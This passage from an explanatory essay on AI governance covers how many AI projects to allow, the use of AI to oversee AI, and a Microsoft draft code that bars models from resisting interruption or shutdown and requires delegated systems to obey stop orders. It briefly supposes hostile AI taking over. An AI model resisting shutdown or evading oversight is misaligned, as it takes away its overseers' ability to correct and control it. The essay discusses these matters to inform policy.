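| 20 | 18.2% | almost 0% | 18.2% |

With these invented numbers, three projects are safer than either one or 20. But if rivalry made every project more careless and doubled its chance of an accident, the risk with three projects would be 6.6%, slightly higher than with one. The choice therefore depends on how much competition increases carelessness and how far anyone can trust the head of a single project. People can disagree about both even if they agree about everything else.

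Governments could avoid part of this conflict by separating who builds AI from who uses it. A single project could give courts, parliaments and opposition parties access to its best models. This would spread the benefits without adding developers who might have accidents, although whoever ran the project could still revoke their access.

Using AI to check AI creates a different conflict. It saves labour and avoids the problem of human reviewers getting bored. But AI companies now use AI for much of their own oversight, including safety tests, and Casper and Mindermann warn that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system. If the benefits agency replaced its reviewers with a second AI system, it might catch more errors but have nobody who could tell whether the second system still worked. Random checks would help only if the agency kept some staff who could judge claims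 themselves.

### What a stop rule leaves open

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. Under the draft, these models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). When a model works on its own, it must stop at an agreed point and may not continue or restart until someone authorises it again. Any AI systems it delegates work to must also obey shutdown orders (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*).

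These rules will prevent some accidents as well as open disobedience if models follow them. A task with a stopping point ends even if nobody notices a problem, whereas an off switch works only if somebody does. Knight Capital's old software kept sending orders in 2012 because it received no signal that it had finished. The rule on delegation matters because stopping one AI system achieves little if it has already passed the work to ten others.

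The draft doesn't settle who should be able to give the order. Gibson mentions only "authorised people". The code's own rules come first, then the policies of the operator (the organisation that deploys the model), then users' preferences. At the benefits agency, the operator would be the government, so a minister could stop the AI or tell it to stop paying a hostile region. Claimants would have no place in the ranking unless they were also users. Operators can't override the code's bans on cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and malicious deepfakes, but a lawful cut in benefits might not violate any of them. The ranking also gives influence to Microsoft, which writes the top-ranked rules, though it invited public comments on the draft for six weeks.

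A model's acceptance of shutdown is also of limited use to an agency that can't pay anyone without the model. The code may even make a fallback more important, because it requires a model to fail at its task if success would seriously violate the rules. For an agency with no other way to process claims, even a proper refusal would have the same effect as an outage. Hennis suggests warning service desks about such refusals in advance.

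Nobody knows yet how well the code works. Microsoft is not using the draft to train its models, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also doesn't apply to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Hennis recommends treating it as evidence of Microsoft's position rather than a control, though some rules, such as the one on stopping points, are specific enough for customers to test.

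### The case for leaving these risks to others

Some people accept that obedient AI could cause serious problems but would still concentrate on misalignment. They argue that few researchers know how to work on it, and that keeping staff ready to replace AI systems would help little if hostile AI had taken over. They also argue that if researchers solved misalignment, loyal AI could help with the other problems. 80,000 Hours lists this last argument among the reasons not to prioritize gradual disempowerment, along with the possibility that no good solutions exist.

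Dividing the effort may do less harm than it sounds, because different people would do the work. Hospital managers can organise drills and constitutional lawyers can draft limits on military AI without taking anyone away from alignment research. These efforts would still compete for money and for the attention of legislators, who may pass only one major AI law in several years.

Another objection is that much of this work already belongs to established fields. Safety engineers have long limited access and built automatic stops, competition authorities deal with dominant companies, and constitutional lawyers think about how to restrain presidents. The objection is largely right about accidents, where the main problem seems to be getting companies to use what engineers already know.

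Established remedies for concentrated power can be slow. The US government sued Google over its dominance in internet search in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025. ChatGPT did not exist when the case began, and the judge wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. A company that gained a decisive lead in AI within a year or two could be beyond the reach of such a case before the case ended.

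The argument that this work diverts effort from misalignment is strongest for gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours mainly recommends more research because it is unclear which measures would help, and the same money might achieve more if spent on misalignment research. The argument is weak when a hospital trains its staff to work without AI, because alignment researchers couldn't provide that training.
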